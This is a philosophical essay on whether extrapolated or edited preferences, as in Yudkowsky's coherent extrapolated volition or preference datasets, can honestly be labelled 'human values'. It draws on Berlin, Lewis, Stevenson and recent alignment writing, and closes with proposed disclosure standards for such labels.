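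Hatreds cancel only when they are roughly equal and opposed. If 95 people out of 100 hate the same five, their wishes reinforce each other. Love can also divide people, as when two mothers each want the last place at a school for their own child. Greater knowledge is a better reason to expect agreement, at least about means. It would probably end disputes over whether a remedy works, but it would not necessarily settle how much freedom to give up for a close-knit society.

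Marta's values might not converge on a single outcome, since how much she came to care about music could depend on whether a great concert or a bad winter came first. If one person can end up with different values depending on the order of events, so could several billion people who influence one another. "Growing up farther together" might bring them closer to agreement, but what they agreed on could depend on who spoke first.

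Agreement would also be weaker evidence of humanity's values than it seems. If everybody read the hypothetical novel that turns its readers into egoists, they would all agree on egoism, but that wouldn't show that humanity had valued egoism all along. We need some reason to think that the procedure helped people see what they cared about instead of making them alike.

Yudkowsky admits that the AI might find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent, and says that it must not then force an answer. But he would let it try a few definitions of "want" until one produced agreement, and would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts at the whole project. Choosing one of three outcomes gives the programmers log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and he thinks sixteen attempts would be far too many. The limit helps, but trying definitions until one produces agreement still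 selects for agreement.

People may not need to agree so much. Carlsmith points out that liberal societies let people with different values live together by giving each of them space and protecting its boundaries. The paperclip sect can keep its boxes as long as it harms nobody. This is more realistic than hoping for convergence, although people still have to agree on what counts as harm and how much space each of them gets.

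### Lewis's poultry-keepers

C. S. Lewis believed that people already agreed about much of morality. He called this shared morality the Tao and held that it was objectively true. *The Abolition of Man* (1943) illustrates it with sayings he collected from many cultures. He feared that scientists would stop believing in the Tao and learn to shape human nature.

Carlsmith sets out the argument in an essay on the book. When humans gain power over nature, some of them gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. Eventually one generation will be able to give its descendants whatever values it likes. Those descendants may inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors will already have decided how those machines will be used. Lewis calls the few people who choose these values "conditioners".

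Parents and teachers have always shaped children, but Lewis thinks that those who believed in the Tao were passing on a standard they also had to follow, like old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners believe in no such standard, and he compares them to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis concludes that all rule is tyranny without a belief in objective value.

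Carlsmith sees a resemblance between Lewis's conditioners and Yudkowsky's programmers. Extrapolating the values of everyone alive spreads the power more widely, but one generation still holds it. He rejects Lewis's conclusion, however. Even if all influence were tyrannical without objective values, that would not show that objective values exist. Ordinary parents would also count as tyrants. A small child has no settled outlook for them to respect, so they can't check whether teaching her to share conflicts with her values.

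Carlsmith also distinguishes changing a person from deciding who will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. This is different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain, because Alice never existed. In Carlsmith's view, Bob is also as free as anyone else, even though you knew what he would choose, because creating him does not use up his freedom.

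This is convincing about Bob. Under Mele's rule, his love of joy is his own, just as it is for the instant copy of Ann. But Lewis's worry about power does not depend on whether each descendant owns his values. Carlsmith himself imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The dictator would still have decided everything, even if each copy's loyalty were entirely the copy's own.

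Declining to choose would not necessarily be better. If the present generation left its descendants' values to chance and natural selection, those descendants would have no more say in them and might fare much worse. Carlsmith recommends great caution instead, and thinks a civilization should become far wiser before it makes any choice it can't undo.

Yudkowsky shares some of this caution. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and notes that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He intended his procedure to give humanity time to grow up before people voted directly. Yet he also guesses that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights, and might impose it on all later generations even if they changed their minds. A permanent ban on torture would be good, but a generation as sure of itself as the one of 1800 could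 also use such a bill to make its mistakes permanent.

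## Whether it is honest to call the result human values

Suppose the builders of an extrapolating AI announced that it follows human values. Marta could reasonably ask which of hers it follows. If the AI had dropped her spite, restated her wish for the grave and predicted a love of music that she has never felt, she might not recognize much of the result. Her complaint would run as follows:

1. When someone calls a list "people's values", readers assume that those people hold them.
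2. The procedure changed or dropped some of what the people hold.
3. Readers also hear approval in the phrase "human values".
4. So whoever uses the phrase gives the result an authority that it has not earned.

A present-tense statement about a person's values, such as "Marta values her health," implies that she holds them now. "Marta would value music if she had taken lessons" is a prediction, and she can't refute it by pointing out that music bores her. Some writers use "human values" for predictions of this sort, but a reader who hasn't been told so will probably think the phrase describes what people value now.

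How much the procedure changed her list also matters. An addition matters more than a deletion because it may introduce something she has never held. Small changes can also add up. Suppose five specialists correct a town's survey in turn, and each alters a random tenth of the answers he receives. Each can truthfully say that he left 90% alone, but only 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59% of the final answers were left alone by all five.

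We can see how much approval a word carries beyond what it describes by comparing it with a neutral description of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains this test with "democracy" and "government where rule is by popular vote". Similarly, "a system aligned with human values" sounds much better than "a system trained on the ratings of 1,000 paid workers", though both might describe the same system.

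Calling the result "human values" gives it authority by using "values" in two senses. Someone might argue that people should be able to live by their own values, and that this system follows human values, so nobody can complain when it overrules them. The first "values" means what people hold, and the second means what the procedure produced. The result might still deserve authority for another reason, such as Harsanyi's moral argument for ignoring malicious preferences.

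### Berlin's "monstrous impersonation"

The classic version of this complaint concerns the word "freedom". *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969, first given as a lecture in 1958) describes how the wish to be one's own master can turn into an excuse for tyranny. People who give in to a craving often feel that part of them has lost to another part. They come to think of a higher self that should rule and a lower self that should obey. Philosophers then enlarge the higher self until it becomes a church, a state or "the great society of the living and the dead and the yet unborn". A ruler can then force people to do something and claim that they are following their own will.

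Berlin does not object to all coercion. He grants that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Suppose Marta is refusing the standard treatment for her illness. Her doctor might claim that:

- the treatment would be good for her;
- she would choose it if she were wiser;
- she really wants it, whatever she says;
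- giving it to her by force would therefore not be coercion.

The doctor may well be right that the treatment is good for Marta and that a wiser Marta would choose it. For Berlin, it follows at most that the wiser Marta would not resist, not that the actual Marta has chosen anything. He calls presenting the wiser woman's choice as the actual Marta's a "monstrous impersonation".

The impersonation matters because it removes the need to justify coercion. A doctor who admits that he is coercing Marta has to show that the benefit is worth it, but he does not have to if he can say that she wills the treatment herself. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin listed good reasons for limiting people's freedom and then added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom".

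People who talk about a "real" self need not be tyrants. *A Third Concept of Liberty*, in the London Review of Books, traces Berlin's wording to the philosopher Bernard Bosanquet, who drew on T. H. Green. Berlin says the metaphor of self-mastery may have been harmless at first, and admits that someone could play the same trick with the freedom to be left alone, by claiming that only the "real" man inside must be left alone. So avoiding a particular word isn't enough. An economist who never mentions values but tells Marta that 0.57 is her "true preference" makes the same mistake.

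### Keeping the compliment and changing the meaning

A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new meaning without much changing its emotional force. The speaker uses it, knowingly or not, to change what listeners favor. Charles Stevenson used the term in a 1938 article, published in Polish as *Definicje perswazyjne* (Stevenson 2015). For example, a ruler who calls obedience "true freedom" wants his subjects to go on approving of freedom while he changes what they get.

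Stevenson imagines a community where "cultured" means widely read and familiar with the arts. People admire these qualities, so the word becomes a compliment. They start applying it loosely to other people they admire, and its meaning blurs. Then someone who cares more about imagination says that imaginative sensitivity is the "real" or "true" meaning of culture. He is moving the compliment from reading to imagination so that people will admire reading less and imagination more, not reporting how anyone uses the word.

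"Human values" is similarly vague and flattering. Someone who says that revenge is not a *true* human value may be redefining the term, as Stevenson's speaker did. They may also be sincere, since the experiments on the true self suggest that people readily mistake what they approve of for part of other people's true selves. Saying that revenge is a human value, but a bad one, would discourage revenge just as clearly without changing what "human values" means.

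The word "true" is only a clue, however. *Human Values*, a short definition on the LessWrong forum, describes human values as the things we care about and would want an aligned superintelligence to protect. It then adds that "true human values" are probably very complex and could be extrapolated in many ways. Here "true" may mean only that people's actual values are more complicated than any short list of them. But a reader could easily move from what people care about to an extrapolation of it without noticing the difference.

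Defenders of the older meaning are also trying to persuade. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from a French research laboratory, objects that Stevenson treats only the person who redefines "culture" as doing so. Someone who insists that culture means books and museums is also using the approval the word carries, to exclude people who aren't well read. Likewise, a critic who insists that "human values" means whatever people want today keeps the term's approval attached to those wishes, including Marta's spite. A broad definition can also extend a word's approval or disapproval to cases that don't deserve it. Pruś and Aberdein (2022), in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?*, give the example of someone who defines racism as any unequal treatment based on ethnicity, and then calls a voter racist for supporting an electoral law that favors minorities.

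Stevenson thought persuasion was sometimes legitimate and even necessary, and objected to it mainly when people presented it as logical analysis. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, cites a remark attributed to Gandhi that defines victory as an outcome in which the defeated do not hate the victor, which hardly anyone would mistake for the dictionary definition. Aberdein concludes that a persuasive definition is legitimate only if the speaker makes clear that it depends on his theory and justifies the new use. The speaker should also be able to explain why he wants the old word instead of a new one.

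This is a good standard, and people who write about corrected preferences could meet it. A planner might say, "By the town's values I mean its residents' wishes without the malicious ones, because I think malice should not count." A resident who disagreed would then know which claim to dispute.

### When "Fred wants box B" is true

Berlin's distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because people sometimes do want what they would choose if they were better informed. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Correcting a friend who says "Fred wants box B" would be pedantic.

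Yudkowsky lists four explanations of why giving Fred box A would not help him. All four fit Fred's case, but they fit Marta's indifference to music much less well.

| What is wrong with giving Fred box A | Is the same true of leaving Marta without music lessons? |
|---|---|
| He would be happier with box B | Perhaps, if she would enjoy playing |
| He would look back and wish he had chosen box B | Perhaps, if she ever learned what she had missed |
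| He wanted "the box containing the diamond" | No, if she has no present wish that the lessons would satisfy |
| If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B | Probably not, since she would need years of practice and not just a fact |

Of these explanations, only the one about "the box containing the diamond" describes what Fred wants now. The others describe how he would feel later or what he would do if he knew more. Because all four agree, we don't need to ask which one makes "Fred wants box B" true. When they disagree, we should go by what the person wants now. By that standard, Marta wants treatment that works, even while she is asking for herbs, but she doesn't want to play the cello, even if she would be happier playing it.

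Yudkowsky says the informed Fred is so close to the actual one that we skip a step and say Fred wants box B, rather than that we have imagined a version of him who does. Skipping that step becomes harder to excuse as the two versions grow more different. Saying "After ten years of education, Fred would probably choose this" is clumsy, but it accurately describes what the speaker has worked out.

Yudkowsky would not let a politician claim to follow Fred's volition if Fred protests after hearing the argument. But Fred might refuse to listen. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and won't consider that it could be in box B, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled here. An honest friend could still say, "Fred wants the diamond and insists on box A." Fred would accept that description, and it explains why someone might be tempted to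 overrule him.

Yudkowsky's reasons for exempting a powerful AI from this limit may justify letting it act where a politician should not. But they don't make it true that Fred wants something he is protesting against. A better predictor could predict more accurately and confidently what Fred *would* want, but that wouldn't change what he wants now.

Another defense is that people often keep an old name for an improved concept, despite Strawson's worry that this changes the subject. Aberdein notes that the followers of Ptolemy and Copernicus defined "planet" differently, but a Copernican accused of talking about something else could point at the planets. Stevenson's 1937 paper *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* tried to substitute a clearer question for the old one about what is good. He said the two questions would be identical only in the sense that a child is identical with the man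 he becomes. He accepted a replacement if people who understood it could say everything they then wanted to say, and never needed the old meaning again.

Marta still needs the old meaning of "what I want", at least to say that she doesn't want what the procedure has produced. If the planner has already named his result "Marta's values", she has to say that she rejects her own values, which sounds like confusion. Astronomers didn't face this problem when they gave up Ptolemy's meaning of "planet", because planets can't object to a new definition.

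### Should people stop using the phrase?

Panickssery (2025), in the LessWrong post *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, objects that the phrase blurs the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good. Panickssery adds that authors who think satisfying human preferences is good often fail to say why. They also leave unclear whether "human" refers to themselves, to most people or to people after long reflection, and tend to assume without argument that people already agree or eventually would.

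Panickssery suggests replacing the phrase "human values" with what the author means. Someone writing about preferences should say whose they are and whether people hold them now or would hold them after reflecting. Someone who means what is good should write "moral goodness", and someone who thinks people's preferences determine what is good should say so.

John Wentworth replied in the comments that the vagueness is useful. When he explains AI alignment to beginners, they want to argue about which values the AI should have. He compares this to a committee that is planning a nuclear power plant but spends most of its time on the color of the bike shed, because everyone feels qualified to discuss paint. Wentworth thinks the hard technical problem is how to point a mind at any goal at all. A vague term lets each listener fill in a goal she likes and focus on the technical problem.

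This may be a good way to teach, but beginners won't know that the vagueness is deliberate unless he tells them. Another commenter made this point and suggested "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead. Wentworth largely agreed and said he usually prefers "target" or "goal" where they make sense. His willingness to give up the phrase counts in his favor, because Stevenson thought that a speaker is not using a persuasive definition if he doesn't care which word people use, as long as they accept his distinction.

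Wentworth has a better reason for keeping the phrase in other contexts. He uses "human values" as a placeholder for something in human minds that he can't yet define but thinks is distinct from preferences, goals, utility and morality. He isn't passing it off as goodness either, since he titled a LessWrong post of November 2, 2025, "Human Values ≠ Goodness". Scientists often need such placeholders. Geneticists, for example, talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of.

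"Human values" can be a placeholder in the statement of a problem, so Wentworth can leave the phrase undefined and still say that nobody yet knows how to make an AI follow human values. But a company that says its AI does follow human values is claiming to have solved the problem, and nobody can check that claim without knowing what the phrase refers to.

Panickssery's replacements are not perfectly clear either. One commenter thought "someone's preferences" and "moral goodness" were about as ambiguous as the phrase they would replace. Another pointed out that if a person wants to go to the store only because she thinks it has the food she wants, "her preference" could mean either the trip or the food. Both are right, but the replacements still help because an author who uses them has to choose between describing people and recommending something, while one who writes "human values" can do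 both without noticing.

### What researchers have counted as human values

AI researchers often use the word "values" vaguely. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values. Many rely on preferences instead, which can reduce complicated, culture-specific ideas to choices between two options.

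Leaving a common word undefined isn't dishonest in itself. But if researchers collect preferences between pairs of answers and then report progress on "human values", readers will think the researchers have learned more than they have. Ahmed and colleagues also describe a move away from human raters toward synthetic data and language models that judge other models. A system trained that way may still reflect what people want, but someone would have to show this, because the judgments no longer come directly from people.

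*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, began with 700,000 anonymized conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude models during one week in February 2025. The researchers kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers required significant interpretation and did not rest mainly on facts. They then had one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, list the values that users expressed and those that Claude's answers showed.

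The model found 2,483 different "human values". The most common was authenticity, in 3.8% of the conversations, followed by efficiency in 2.6% and clarity in 2.2%. It found none in 54.9% of the conversations, which leaves about 139,000 with at least one. These frequencies don't show how much people care about each value, because the values people mention depend on what they are asking for. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter is likely to mention clarity and unlikely to mention her children, even if she cares about them far more.

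The method also affected which values made the list. To protect users' privacy, the researchers counted only values that people stated outright. If a user said she wanted a family reunion to strengthen family bonds and mentioned what the options cost, the model would list "family bonds" but not a concern for poorer relatives. For Claude, the researchers also counted values it only implied, so "value" has a broader meaning for the AI than for the people. They also removed any value that appeared in only one or a few conversations. If Marta had written that she wanted to lie beside her husband so that their souls could reunite, her reason might well have been too unusual to keep.

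Yet Huang and colleagues' list of human values includes objectionable ones, such as deception and rule-breaking, which Claude tended to resist. They also explain what they mean by "human values" and how they arrived at the list, so a careful reader of the paper would not be misled, though someone who saw only a headline about "2,483 human values" might be.

The paper also shows that a developer can describe its aims without the phrase "human values". Huang and colleagues say that Claude was trained under a "helpful, harmless, honest" framework. People can disagree about whether those are the right aims or whether Claude meets them, but nobody would take them for a summary of what humanity wants.

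### False, misleading and vague labels

False, misleading and vague labels need different remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them. Critics of the phrase "human values" sometimes treat all its faults as dishonesty.

| Label | What happened | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta wants the operation" | She understood the odds and refused | False |
| "A complete list of Marta's wishes" | A planner removed her spite | False |
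| "Marta's wishes" | A planner removed her spite and didn't mention it | Misleading |
| "Our system follows human values" | The company never explains what it means | Vague, and probably misleading |
| "How can an AI learn human values?" | A researcher is introducing an unsolved problem | Vague but mostly harmless |

A speaker has to drop a false label but can keep a misleading one by adding the missing information. If the label is only vague, the speaker just has to choose a meaning, and even that may be unnecessary in casual conversation.

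Whether the speaker is dishonest depends on what he knows and intends, so none of these faults proves that he is. A researcher may sincerely think that his procedure has uncovered what people really value. He becomes dishonest if he knows that readers will assume people accepted the result, knows that they didn't, and keeps the label because it wins support. Once someone has pointed out the misunderstanding to him, it is harder for him to claim that he didn't know.

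### What an honest label should disclose

Each part of Marta's complaint suggests something a label should disclose. Readers need to know whose preferences went in if they can't tell who "human" refers to. They also need to know what changed, or they will assume that people hold everything on the list. They should learn who made the changes and why, since correcting a mistake about herbs and excluding a wish on moral grounds need different defenses. Finally, they need to know whether the people concerned would accept the result, to guard against the impersonation Berlin described.

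| What to disclose | The corrected value of life with Marta's bad back |
|---|---|
| Whose preferences went in | Marta's, adjusted with figures from 25 students |
| What changed | 0.85 became 0.57 |
| Who changed it, and why | An economist who thinks that she misjudged the odds and gave losses too much weight |
| Whether she would accept it | Nobody has asked her, but it conflicts with the 15% limit she set on the risk of death |

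With this information, a surgeon would be much less likely to mistake the 0.57 for Marta's opinion.

People's current selves have to decide whether they accept the result, not later selves that the procedure has changed. They should also know that someone edited it, since otherwise they may defend it as their own, as participants in the choice-blindness surveys did. When the result concerns a large group, the label should include how many people rejected it, not just the claim that "humanity" accepts it.

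Asking people whether they accept the result does not give each of them a veto. In the vote on the street market, the 15 spiteful residents would object to being ignored, but the council may still be right to keep the market. It could announce: "Of 100 residents, 55 wanted to close the market and 45 wanted to keep it. We set aside 15 of the votes for closing because we judged them malicious." Unlike "Our town values its market", this statement lets residents decide whether the council had good reason to ignore those votes.

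Details that don't fit in a title or press release can go elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't justify the shorter phrase. Similarly, a company that adds sugar and water to orange juice may still sell the drink, as long as it prints the ingredients on the carton and doesn't call the drink pure juice. A short name for the council's result could be "Edited preferences of 100 residents".

Disclosing what changed is harder when nobody knows. The developers of a language model may be able to say whose ratings they collected but not how training on those ratings affected every answer the model gives. They can at least admit this and describe the method without making claims about whose values resulted.

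"Coherent extrapolated volition" is in this respect a more honest name than "human values", because readers can tell from "extrapolated" that people may not hold the result yet, and Yudkowsky says plainly that he would start from everyone alive. But he also warns that a name doesn't guarantee that a process fits it. Someone could apply the term "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that infers Fred's wishes from the waving leaves of an imaginary potted plant put in his place. If people today can't understand what the extrapolation produces, nobody can find out whether they would accept it, and the builders could honestly say only that, according to their machine, humanity would want this.
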